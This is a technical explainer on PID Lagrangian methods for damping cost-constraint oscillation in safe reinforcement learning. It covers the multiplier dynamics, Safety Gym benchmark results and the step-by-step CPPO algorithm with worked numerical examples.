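# PID Lagrangian methods for damping constraint oscillation in safe reinforcement learning

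## Cost limits, Lagrange multipliers and PID control

PID Lagrangian methods are algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error but must keep some measure of harm under a fixed limit. The agent collects reward for doing the task and cost for unsafe events, such as driving into a forbidden area. A number called the Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and the training algorithm raises or lowers it according to the agent's recent cost. The usual way of adjusting the multiplier reacts late, so cost swings above and below the limit, sometimes throughout training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated this as a control engineering problem. They reduced the swings by adjusting the multiplier with a proportional–integral–derivative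 (PID) controller, the kind used in cruise control.

### The constrained problem

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to each possible action in every state of the world. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return J(π), the average total reward the agent collects when it follows π.

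A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) At each step the environment issues a cost alongside the reward, and the cost return J_C(π) is the average total cost under π. The designer chooses a cost limit d, and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The formal definition allows several costs, each with its own limit, but Stooke and colleagues combine them into one. The definition also uses a discount factor to give later steps less weight, whereas the robot experiments below add up the cost over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to time limit. The error is J_C − d, and the policy violates the cost limit when the error is positive.

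Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event allows training as usual, but the right penalty is hard to choose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, using penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. At 1, the robot earned reward but incurred massive costs. At 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. There is no way to work out the right weight from the safety requirement in advance, whereas a limit such as "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode" states the requirement directly.

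The problem as written above constrains only the final policy. That is enough if all the learning happens in a simulator. But a robot arm that learns on a factory floor can damage the plant or hurt someone during training, so Stooke and colleagues posed a stricter problem: maximise J(π_k) at training iteration k while J_C(π_m) ≤ d holds for every iteration m from 0 to k. No method of the kind discussed here fully meets this constraint. Ray, Achiam and Amodei noted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that standard algorithms learning only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. The PID methods are mainly meant to make violations during training fewer and smaller.

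### The multiplier and its plain update

The classical way to handle a constraint is to move it into the objective. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the agent maximises L over policies. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so this is equivalent to maximising J − λJ_C, which subtracts λ units of reward for each unit of cost. The Lagrangian method finds λ by minimising L over λ, which raises λ when the policy is over the cost limit and lowers it when the policy is under. Under suitable conditions, the policy at the equilibrium of these two optimisations is the best one that obeys the constraint.

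The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d). A small step downhill therefore adds a multiple of the error, which gives the plain Lagrangian update:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d)).

K_I is the multiplier's learning rate. The maximum keeps λ from going below zero, because a negative λ would reward the agent for unsafe events. Suppose the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. If the agent then runs a batch of episodes with an average cost of 45, the error is 45 − 25 = 20, and λ rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.7.

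Most of the work that follows uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the policy between multiplier updates. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes of gradient updates over that batch. A clip in its objective removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from what it was when the agent collected the data.

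PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with J − λJ_C in place of J and one multiplier update per round. The change takes a few lines of code and suits almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, which explains much of its popularity. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, lists overshoot among its drawbacks, along with sensitivity to the starting value and learning rate of λ. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward; if they are too small, it may break the constraint.

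Starting the multiplier at a high value does not solve the problem of a late penalty. Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple tasks. The agent respected the limit, but its return could be substantially lower. They also pointed out that the correct multiplier can change during training. In one of their runs, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned how to run. Its cost then jumped, and the multiplier needed time to catch up. The convergence proofs offer little reassurance about such delays, because they assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues observe that the agent may then pass through many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect.

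### What a PID controller does

Take a car with its cruise control set to 20 metres per second, at the foot of a hill. The controller compares the set speed with the measured speed. The difference is the error e, and the controller opens the throttle by

u = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D de/dt.

The three coefficients are the gains, and each term draws on a different part of the error's history.

The proportional term depends on the current error, so a car below its set speed immediately gets more throttle. This term alone can't hold the set speed on a hill, because the car needs extra throttle for the whole climb and the proportional term supplies it only while the car is slow. In the simple linear car model from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* (2020), a car with a proportional gain of 0.5 settles about 1 metre per second below the set speed on a 4-degree slope. A larger gain narrows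 the gap without closing it, and too large a gain can make a system unstable.

The integral term depends on the sum of past errors. If the car held a steady speed 1 metre per second below the target, the sum would keep growing and the throttle would keep opening, so the speed could not stay constant. The car can therefore settle only at zero error. Åström and Murray prove this assuming only that a steady state exists, which is why an integral term is so useful when there is no good model of the system being controlled.

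Because the integral term is a sum of past errors, it responds late. At the foot of the hill the sum is close to zero, so the car slows down before the throttle opens much. The sum peaks when the car returns to 20 metres per second. The throttle is then open wider than the hill requires, so the car is still accelerating, and the sum falls only while the car is going too fast. In Åström and Murray's examples, a larger integral gain corrects errors sooner but makes the oscillation worse. The effect is most obvious when the throttle reaches its limit. In their simulation of a 6-degree slope, the sum keeps growing even though the engine is already at full output, which engineers call integral windup, and the car goes well over its set speed before it settles.

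The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing. Together, the proportional and derivative terms act on a forecast made by extending the error's current trend a little way into the future, so the controller can ease off the throttle before the car reaches the set speed. Noise in the speedometer reading looks like rapid change, so the derivative term amplifies it and makes the forecast less reliable. Industrial controllers often omit the term for this reason. A survey cited by Åström and Murray, covering more than 100 boiler-turbine units in China's Guangdong province, found that 94.4 per cent of the controllers used only the proportional and integral terms.

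In constrained reinforcement learning, the measured quantity is the average episode cost J_C, the target is the limit d, and the control is the multiplier λ. The agent's pursuit of reward corresponds to the hill, because it keeps pushing the cost up, and pushes harder whenever the agent finds a faster way to do its task. The error is J_C − d, with the opposite sign from the car's, because increasing λ lowers the cost.

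In the plain update, if λ starts at zero and the clip has not taken effect, λ equals K_I times the sum of all the errors so far. This is integral control with the other two gains at zero, and Stooke and colleagues start from this observation. The small example above behaves like the car. If the average cost falls from 45 to 35 to 25 over three rounds, λ climbs from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.8 and then stays at 0.8, so the penalty is heaviest when the violation has disappeared. Cost then tends to drop well below the limit, λ falls, and the cycle can begin again. Their rule adds proportional and derivative terms and keeps the integral one, since without it a steady violation could remain at the end of training.

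### Safety Gym and the 2019 benchmark

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from Safety Gym, a family of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. They built it because researchers had been testing safe-exploration methods in different environments with different scoring, and nobody could compare the results.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a flat plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Doggo has four legs with three controlled joints each, and must learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. Each robot can be given three tasks. In Goal it travels to a series of marked positions, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it pushes a box to a target. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new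 random layout, so the agent cannot memorise a route.

The robot incurs costs from elements of the environment that it should avoid. Hazards are circles on the ground that don't block the robot but that it should not enter. Vases are fragile objects, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects that the robot must not touch. In Button tasks, pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe contact. By default, a step with any unsafe contact costs 1 and every other step costs 0, so an episode's cost is its number of unsafe steps. Level 1 tasks contain some of these elements, and level 2 tasks are dense with them. Each name combines the robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1 or DoggoButton2. There are 18 constrained tasks, plus nine level 0 versions with nothing to avoid.

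Safety Gym depended on a software interface to MuJoCo that lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a maintained successor that keeps the three robots and three tasks and adds new ones. It also adjusted the physics of Point and Car to stop these robots from physically shaking, so scores from the two suites may not match exactly.

Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25, or 2.5 per cent of an episode's steps. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000. If the multiplier is updated once per batch, it changes only about 330 times in a run, each time based on a fairly noisy cost estimate from some 30 episodes.

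They compared five algorithms. PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update may move the policy, optimize only reward. Two more algorithms add a Lagrange multiplier to PPO and TRPO. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO; Achiam et al., 2017), computes a new multiplier from scratch at every update to keep each successive policy close to the limit. The table gives averages over all 18 constrained tasks, with three runs of each, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

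| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end of training | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The two Lagrangian baselines finished almost at the cost limit. CPO earned about three times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but its constraint violation was well over half that of the unconstrained agent. Ray and colleagues ranked any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that keeps it, so CPO ranked below the Lagrangian methods. Those methods gave up a lot of reward to keep the constraint, especially with the Doggo robot, where PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.0.

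The result surprised Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, because it contradicted the 2017 paper, where CPO had held cost close to the limit while a Lagrangian baseline often corrected too much or too little. They blamed approximation errors in CPO and inferred that the new tasks were harder than the old ones. However, they had also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version used as a safety margin, and they tuned every method by hand. The comparison therefore does not settle how good CPO can be.

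Neither safety column in the table would necessarily reveal an oscillating cost. A run that alternates between episodes costing 0 and episodes costing 50 has the same cost per step as a run that stays at 25, and it can look safe if training ends when its cost is low. Ray and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their measure. Stooke and colleagues later counted only the cost above the limit, so the steady run scores zero and the oscillating one does not. They concluded from the benchmark that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better with less computation, and that the multiplier's update needed fixing.

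## Why the multiplier oscillates and what the added terms change

The oscillation is much older than safe reinforcement learning. In *Constrained Differential Optimization*, Platt and Barr (1988) wanted neural networks whose outputs obey a strict rule, such as a salesman's tour that passes through every city. They posed this as minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x is a list of adjustable numbers. In safe reinforcement learning, x holds the policy's weights, f is minus the return, and g is the error J_C − d. But g(x) = 0 requires the error to be exactly zero, whereas a cost limit also allows negative errors.

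### The plain update as a mass on a spring

For this problem the Lagrangian is f + λg. Gradient descent on x and λ together fails, because with x frozen the Lagrangian falls without end as λ runs off towards plus or minus infinity. Platt and Barr therefore reversed the direction for λ, so that x moves downhill while λ moves uphill:

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

A dot marks a rate of change over training time, which the analysis treats as continuous, and ∇ marks a gradient. The constant α sets how fast λ changes, so it corresponds to K_I. The second equation is the plain Lagrangian update without clipping λ at zero.

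Now take the rate of change of the first equation. As x moves, ∇f changes at the rate ∇²f ẋ and ∇g at the rate ∇²g ẋ, where ∇² marks the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Meanwhile λ changes at the rate αg. Collecting the pieces gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The same equation describes a weight on a spring moving through a thick fluid. The first term is acceleration. The middle term is friction, and A is the damping matrix. The last term is the force of the spring, which pulls x towards the place where the error is zero and pulls harder when α is larger. The weight reaches its resting point at speed, passes through, and swings back, and only friction brings it to rest.

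Platt and Barr proved this with an energy argument. Let E = ½|ẋ|² + ½αg², the kinetic energy plus the energy stored in the spring. Along any path, E changes at the rate −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, ẋᵀAẋ is positive whenever x moves, so friction reduces the energy, and a system that stays bounded settles with the constraint satisfied. A is always positive definite when f is a strictly convex quadratic and the constraint is linear.

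When A is not positive definite, the oscillation may not die out. In one of Platt and Barr's examples, a network had to recover a pattern of ones and zeros from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, so ∇²f was zero, and the network oscillated without damping. They fixed this by adding a penalty proportional to g² to the objective, which is the idea behind the augmented Lagrangian and is closely related to the proportional term below. A penalty strength of 0.2 was enough, and anything from 0.02 to 2.0 worked. A is not guaranteed to be positive definite for a neural network policy either, so the analysis explains why cost oscillates in deep reinforcement learning but does not guarantee that the oscillation will die out.

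### A worked example

Suppose that x is simply the agent's average cost, that the agent would earn most at x = 2, and that the cost limit is 1. Let f = ½a(x − 2)² with a = 0.2, and let α = 1. With one variable and a linear constraint, ∇g is 1 and A is just a:

ẍ + 0.2ẋ + (x − 1) = 0.

At x = 1 the slope of f is −0.2, so the multiplier that holds the agent at the limit is λ = 0.2.

The glossary of Platt's doctoral thesis, *Constraint Methods for Neural Networks and Computer Graphics* (1989), gives c² = 4km as the condition for critical damping in a system mẍ + cẋ + kx = 0. Critical damping is the border between oscillating and not oscillating. The damping ratio is therefore c/(2√(km)), which here is 0.2/2 = 0.1.

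Suppose the agent starts at x = 2, the cost it prefers without a penalty, with λ = 0. For a damping ratio ζ below 1, the first overshoot is the fraction e^(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)) of the starting error, here 73 per cent. Cost falls through the limit to 0.27, which wastes reward, then climbs back to 1.53, which violates the constraint. Each swing is 73 per cent as large as the one before.

The swings are this large because λ peaks just as cost falls back to the limit, and here that peak is about 1.05, five times the 0.2 that the agent needs in the long run. When the swings are steady, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) after cost does. Stooke and colleagues plotted this lag in a training run on DoggoButton1 and recognised it as a sign of a badly tuned integral controller.

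Changing α in the plain update gives either a slow response or an oscillating one. At α = 0.01 the damping ratio is exactly 1 and the swings disappear, but the multiplier changes so slowly that cost takes 47 time units to get within 0.05 of the limit. For every α above 0.01, the swings shrink as e^(−0.1t), so raising α makes them faster but doesn't make them fade sooner. Platt and Barr reported that settling generally takes longer as the constraint gets stronger.

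The step sizes used in practice fall in the oscillating regime. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, analysed the same oscillator and compared the default step sizes in three widely used Lagrangian codebases. The multiplier's step size was 117 to 167 times the policy's, whereas the usual convergence proofs need the multiplier to be slower than the policy. Baelde treats these ratios as upper bounds, but they are far from the slow-multiplier regime in which the policy and multiplier cannot oscillate.

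### The proportional term adds friction

Stooke and colleagues left the equation for x alone and changed only the one for λ:

λ̇ = αg + βġ.

Adding up both sides over time gives λ = α∫g dt + βg, plus a constant set by the starting point, so β is the proportional gain K_P. Since ġ = ∇gᵀẋ, repeating the derivation above produces one new term:

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0.

The proportional term changes only the damping and leaves the restoring force and equilibrium the same. It adds the matrix β∇g∇gᵀ, which dissipates energy at the rate βġ². The matrix is positive semi-definite, so this rate is never negative, and it is zero when x moves without changing the cost. The proportional term therefore damps both increases and decreases in cost but does not resist movement between policies with the same cost.

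In the example, the friction coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.2 + β. With β = 1, the damping ratio is 1.2/2 = 0.6, and the overshoot drops from 73 per cent to about 9 per cent. With β = 1.8, the ratio is 1, and cost approaches the limit without crossing it. It gets within 0.05 of the limit in 4.7 time units, a tenth of the time the plain update took when it was slowed down to reach the same damping ratio. The improvement comes from setting the friction separately from the spring stiffness.

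Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, worked out the general one-variable case. If a is the curvature of f and c the slope of the constraint, the critical gain is

β = (2|c|√α − a)/c²,

which gives 1.8 here. Below it the system swings, and well above it the system becomes sluggish. With β = 5, the violation in the example takes 3.7 time units to halve, compared with 1.7 at the critical gain. More proportional control is better only up to a point.

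The overshoot also depends on the starting value of λ. The figures above assume that λ begins at 0 and then follows its rate equation. A controller that computes λ directly as α∫g dt + βg, as the 2020 algorithm does, begins at λ = β because the error is already 1. It pushes harder at first, and the overshoot becomes 19 per cent for β = 1 and 8 per cent for β = 1.8. The damping ratios are unchanged, so later swings still fade at the same rate. Even a critically damped system can cross the limit from some starting points.

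### The derivative term adds inertia

In the equation for λ̇, the derivative term appears as the second derivative of the error:

λ̇ = αg + γg̈.

Here γ is the derivative gain K_D. The second derivative g̈ has two parts, ∇gᵀẍ, which comes from the acceleration of x, and ẋᵀ∇²gẋ, which comes from the curvature of the constraint. Substituting them gives

Bẍ + Aẋ + (αg + γẋᵀ∇²gẋ)∇g = 0, with B = I + γ∇g∇gᵀ,

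where I is the identity matrix. Stooke and colleagues multiply through by B⁻¹ to leave ẍ on its own, which puts B⁻¹ in front of both the damping and the spring and so weakens them. In the form above, B takes the place of the mass. The derivative term makes x heavier in the direction that changes cost.

The other new term, γẋᵀ∇²gẋ, is a force that depends on speed and curvature. If cost curves upward along the direction of travel, the force pushes cost down before it starts rising faster. If cost curves downward, the force pushes cost up, which opposes the spring force during a violation. Stooke and colleagues concluded that the term acts predictively but may be prone to instability.

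The worked example has a linear constraint, so the curvature force vanishes and only the inertia is left. With γ = 1 and no proportional term, the equation becomes 2ẍ + 0.2ẋ + (x − 1) = 0. The damping ratio is 0.2/(2√2), or about 0.07, lower than for the plain update. The overshoot rises from 73 to 80 per cent, and the swings take twice as long to fade. With all three terms, the ratio is

ζ = (a + β)/(2√(α(1 + γ))).

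Every increase in γ lowers it. With γ = 1, critical damping needs β ≈ 2.6 instead of 1.8.

It is surprising that the proportional term damps the oscillation, since the derivative term does so in most textbook examples. When a motor moves a robot arm, the control signal sets the arm's acceleration, so a signal proportional to velocity acts as friction. In the equations above, λ sets the velocity of x directly. This shifts each term's role by one derivative, so the proportional term acts as friction and the derivative term acts as mass.

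It is uncertain whether cost responds to λ in this way during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) models cost as a second-order system in which the multiplier drives the acceleration of cost. In that model, a derivative term would add damping and a proportional term would add stiffness. A policy trained by an optimizer with momentum may well behave more like this, because it keeps moving for a while after the penalty changes. Stooke and colleagues did find that derivative control removed cost overshoot in training runs, which the one-variable example gives no reason to expect. The example is therefore good evidence about the 2020 equations but much weaker evidence about how K_D affects a neural network.

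### What was left to prove

The 2020 derivation gives only the form of the dynamics. For the proportional term, Stooke and colleagues could rely on Platt and Barr's convergence result, because the conditions at the solution are the same and the matrix the term adds cannot reduce the damping. They left a more rigorous analysis of the new terms and a theory of how to choose α, β and γ to future work.

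*A Unified Control-Theoretic Framework for Saddle-Point Dynamics in Constrained Optimization* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) provides part of that analysis for the same continuous equations with all three terms. If f is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the constraints are linear and independent of one another, the system converges exponentially fast for every positive integral gain and all non-negative proportional and derivative gains.

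However, we can learn little about damping from their guarantee. With the example's numbers, their bound on the convergence rate is 0.05 for both β = 0 and β = 1.8, while the true rate is 0.1 for β = 0 and 1 for β = 1.8. The bound does not reflect this tenfold gain, which is the reason for adding a proportional term. It does reflect the slowdown from the derivative term, since γ = 1 halves both the bound and the true rate.

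In simulations by Centorrino and colleagues, increasing the derivative gain could slow convergence on a quadratic problem with ten variables and two constraints, as the bound suggests. But on a small two-level optimization problem with noise added to the constraint, the simulation did not converge without a derivative term, and larger derivative gains reduced the overshoot. A likely reason for the difference is that a computer simulates these equations in discrete steps, and the derivative term's extra inertia slows motions that are too fast for the step size. This is a single example with hand-picked settings, but it suggests that the derivative term may help in ways that the continuous equations do not capture.

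A cost limit is an inequality constraint, which the same group addressed in *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026). Its proportional–integral controller for inequalities keeps the multiplier from going negative and lets the stored sum decay to zero while the constraint is slack. This prevents integral windup, the build-up that made the cruise-controlled car speed past its target. *SPPID* proves exponential convergence from any starting point for strongly convex objectives with linear constraints, and from starting points near the solution for curved equality constraints. However, only the equality controller has a derivative term, and the theorems don't cover full PID control of a cost limit with a neural network as the policy.

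### What the equations leave out

The equations omit the clip that keeps λ from going below zero. Without it, the plain update in the example takes λ down to −0.42 during the first dip. With the clip, λ stays at zero while cost drifts slowly back up to the limit. The next peak is then 0.17 above the limit instead of 0.53, so the clip provides some damping by itself.

The advice about α also changes when cost approaches the limit slowly from below with λ at zero, because a faster multiplier then stops the rise sooner. Raising α from 1 to 100 cuts the peak from 0.17 to 0.02, although the swings last just as long. This fits the training runs of Stooke and colleagues, where the swings shrank as K_I increased.

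Baelde found that in a simulated environment whose conditions varied in a regular cycle, a trained agent's multiplier could lock into oscillation at half the frequency of that cycle. The linear equations predicted that a proportional term would not remove this locking. In the trained agent, the term removed most of it because the multiplier was repeatedly clipped at zero, which disrupted the oscillation, but most of the lost return was not recovered.

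The equations also assume that the controller knows the cost exactly. In the 2020 experiments, each training iteration collected 13,312 steps, enough for only about 13 complete episodes. An integral term averages out the noise from such a small sample, but a proportional term passes it directly into λ. Sohrabi and colleagues had this problem when they trained a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates to ten groups of people. A plain proportional term made the multipliers noisy and training unstable, and they fixed this by smoothing the error with a heavy running average.

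Finally, the equations use continuous time, while a real multiplier changes once per iteration. In the 2020 experiments, the policy made eight passes of gradient updates over each batch under the same λ. If λ is held fixed for one unit of time between updates in the worked example, the plain update still oscillates and settles as before. But with β = 1.8, the ideal gain in continuous time, the error changes sign at every update and eventually grows by a third each time. If λ is updated ten times as often, the same gain works as intended.

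So the right proportional gain depends on the curvature of the problem and how far the policy moves between multiplier updates. Neither is known before training, and both can change as the agent learns. The equations show why a proportional term should help and why too much of it should hurt, but they can't be used to calculate the right gain.

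## The 2020 algorithm step by step

Stooke and colleagues split their method into a training loop, which accepts any rule for computing λ from past costs, and the PID rule. The loop can also run the plain update, which gives a baseline that differs only in the update rule. They built the loop on PPO and called the result constraint-controlled PPO (CPPO).

### The training loop

Each iteration has four steps:

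1. Run the current policy and record every state, action, reward and cost.
2. Estimate the average episode cost J_C from the new data and add it to the history.
3. Compute λ from the history and the cost limit d.
4. Update the policy and its critics, using the new λ.

Because λ comes before the policy update, a rise in cost strengthens the penalty in the same iteration.

The cost estimate in step 2 lags slightly behind the current policy. In the 2020 experiments, 104 copies of the environment ran in parallel for 128 steps per iteration. A 1,000-step episode therefore spans almost eight iterations, and the policy changes several times before the episode ends. Only episodes that end during the batch count towards J_C, so the controller receives the cost of a mixture of recent policies, on average about four iterations old.

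A critic is a network that predicts how much reward or cost will follow from a given state. PPO compares what happened after an action with the critic's prediction, and makes the action more likely if the outcome was better than expected. Some earlier Lagrangian algorithms trained one critic on reward minus λ times cost, which causes problems when λ changes quickly. For example, if the agent can expect 10 more units of reward and 20 of cost from some state, the combined value is 10 − 89 = −79 at λ = 4.45 and −41 at λ = 2.55, although neither the state nor the agent's behaviour has changed. Achiam (2021), one of the method's inventors, warned in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a single critic may not keep up with such changes.

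CPPO instead predicts reward and cost separately. Neither prediction depends on λ, which the algorithm uses only when it combines the two signals to update the policy. CPPO also gives cost its own clipped objective, so clipping discourages large policy changes when lowering cost as well as when raising reward.

The critics discount cost by a factor of 0.99 per step, while the controller uses the undiscounted total over the episode, which is what the limit applies to. The policy update therefore reduces a slightly different quantity from the one the limit restricts. The controller's integral term compensates by adjusting λ until the undiscounted total meets the limit.

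### The PID rule

At each iteration the controller receives J_C and computes

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_PΔ + K_I I + K_D∂).

The algorithm then stores J_C as J_prev for the next iteration. Both I and J_prev start at zero. Δ is the error, I is the running sum of errors, and ∂ is the latest rise in cost.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the average costs in four successive iterations are 60, 45, 30 and 22, and the illustrative gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01. In the first iteration Δ = 35, I = 35 and ∂ = 60, so λ = 3.5 + 0.35 + 0.6 = 4.45. The last column of the table gives the plain update with the same K_I.

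| Iteration | Cost J_C | Error Δ | Sum I | Rise ∂ | λ, PID | λ, integral only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 35 | 60 | 4.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 55 | 0 | 2.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 22 | −3 | 57 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The PID multiplier is largest when the violation is largest, and it starts falling while cost is still well above the limit. By the third iteration, with cost at 30, it has fallen to a quarter of its first value. The integral-only multiplier keeps rising until cost has fallen past the limit, and at iteration 4 it is still near its peak.

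The table gives both controllers the same costs so that the multipliers are comparable. In a real run the costs would differ, because a penalty of 0.35 would probably not reduce cost as fast as a penalty of 4.45.

Because J_prev starts at zero, the first derivative term is computed as if the cost had risen from 0 to 60, which adds 0.6 to the first PID value of λ. Without this jump, that value would be 3.85. The jump grows with K_D, and starting J_prev at the first measured cost would remove it.

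### What each clip does

Clipping I at zero prevents windup while the cost is below the limit. Suppose an untrained agent barely moves for 200 iterations and its average cost is 15, which is 10 under the limit. Without the clip, I would fall to −2,000. If the agent then learned to move and its cost rose to 45, the proportional term would add 2.0 to λ, but the integral term would subtract 20. λ would stay at zero for about 90 iterations of violation. With the clip, I stays at zero while the agent is under the limit, and the penalty begins with the first violation.

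This protection works in one direction only, because the 2020 rule sets no upper bound on the sum. If the agent fails to meet the limit, λ grows for as long as the violation lasts. Some libraries later capped λ.

The clip on ∂ makes the derivative term act only when cost is rising. Without it, a fast drop in cost would lower the penalty while the agent was still unsafe. In the example, with K_D = 0.1, the drop from 60 to 45 would subtract 1.5, making the second multiplier 1.05 instead of 2.55 while cost was still 20 above the limit. However, an unclipped term would also ease off the penalty as cost fell quickly towards the limit, which could reduce the undershoot. Stooke and colleagues chose not to impede decreases, which makes sense if a violation matters more than some lost reward. Because of the clip, the continuous equations of the previous section, which treat increases and decreases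 alike, describe this term only when cost is rising.

The derivative term can act before any violation occurs. Stooke and colleagues considered a slower approach to the limit useful when people are monitoring a system and may need to intervene. If cost rises from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, ∂ is 10 and the derivative term adds to λ. However, Δ is −5, so the proportional term subtracts 0.5 from λ when K_P = 0.1. If I is zero, the derivative term then produces a penalty only when K_D is above 0.05.

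The final clip keeps λ from going negative, as in the plain update, but does not change I. Suppose cost in the example falls to 15 at a fifth iteration. Then Δ is −10, I is 47, and the terms add up to −1.0 + 0.47 = −0.53, so λ is zero. If cost returns to 25 at the sixth iteration, λ becomes 0.57, of which 0.47 comes from the stored sum and 0.10 from the rise in cost. The controller can therefore drop the penalty to zero for an iteration and still keep, in I, its estimate of the penalty the agent needs in the long run.

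The algorithm does not clip the error Δ, because a negative error must be able to lower λ for the proportional term to damp oscillation on both sides of the limit. When the cost is steady at the limit, only the integral term is nonzero, so λ equals K_I I.

### Why λ is a sum and not an increment

Achiam's thesis writes λ as a starting value plus the three PID terms. Adding these terms to the old λ instead would be a mistake, because the integral term already accumulates past errors. The mistake is easy to make because people usually write the plain update as an increment, λ ← λ + K_IΔ.

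Adding the three terms to the previous λ would accumulate each of them over iterations. The proportional term would become an integral term with gain K_P, the integral term would become a sum of sums, and the derivative term would act roughly like a proportional one. In the worked example, λ would go 4.45, 7.00, 8.10, 8.37, still rising at iteration 4 although cost is already below the limit. The oscillation would probably be worse than under the plain update.

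In OmniSafe, the comment above the PID code mistakenly gives the incremental formula, but the code itself correctly recomputes λ from its three parts. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024), which applies a similar controller to policies pretrained on recorded data, explains that recomputing λ avoids a second integrator.

Control engineers have an incremental form that works. It adds the change in each term to the previous λ, for example K_P times the change in error. Without clipping, this gives the same λ as the 2020 rule, but the two can differ when λ is clipped at zero. Suppose cost has been steady at 5, with λ at zero, and then rises to 20, still under the limit of 25. The incremental form adds 1.5 for the change in error, subtracts 0.05 for the integral term and adds 0.15 for the derivative term, so λ jumps to 1.6, while the 2020 rule keeps it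 at zero.

The algorithm recomputes λ at the first iteration, overwriting its initial value. A nonzero starting multiplier therefore has to go into the integral term, which is where OmniSafe puts it.

### Dividing the objective by 1 + λ

When λ is large, the gradient of J − λJ_C is large too, and a single update can change the policy enough to destabilize learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ. For a given λ this does not change which policy is best, because it divides every policy's score by the same positive number. They also do this for their plain Lagrangian baselines, so the division does not explain any difference between the two methods in their experiments.

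Writing u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy gradient becomes

(1 − u)∇J − u∇J_C.

The two weights always add up to 1, and u is the weight on cost. In the example, the PID multiplier gives cost a weight of 82 per cent at iteration 1, then 72, 52 and 21 per cent. The integral-only multiplier gives cost 26, 35, 38 and 36 per cent.

The division also means that changing λ has less effect when λ is already high. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves half of the total weight to cost, while raising it from 9 to 10 moves less than 1 per cent. Stooke and colleagues noted that a controller could set u directly, between 0 and 1, and that this might work better in some cases, but they left it to future work. Their gradient formula also has an optional factor that balances the sizes of the reward and cost gradients. They kept this factor at 1, where it has no effect, except when testing it.

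### Handling noise

Anyone who copies only the published pseudocode will get a much noisier controller than the one in the 2020 experiments. Achiam lists the omissions. To keep the batch-to-batch noise in cost out of λ, the inventors smoothed the signals behind the proportional and derivative terms and compared costs several iterations apart. With their settings, the rule becomes

Δ̃ ← 0.95Δ̃ + 0.05Δ

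J̃ ← 0.9J̃ + 0.1J_C

∂ = max(0, J̃ − J̃ from 15 iterations earlier)

λ = max(0, K_PΔ̃ + K_I I + K_D∂).

The tildes mark running averages. Each new error gets a weight of 5 per cent in the smoothed error, and each new cost 10 per cent in the smoothed cost. OmniSafe's code and the 2024 paper on policy finetuning both use the raw error in the integral term.

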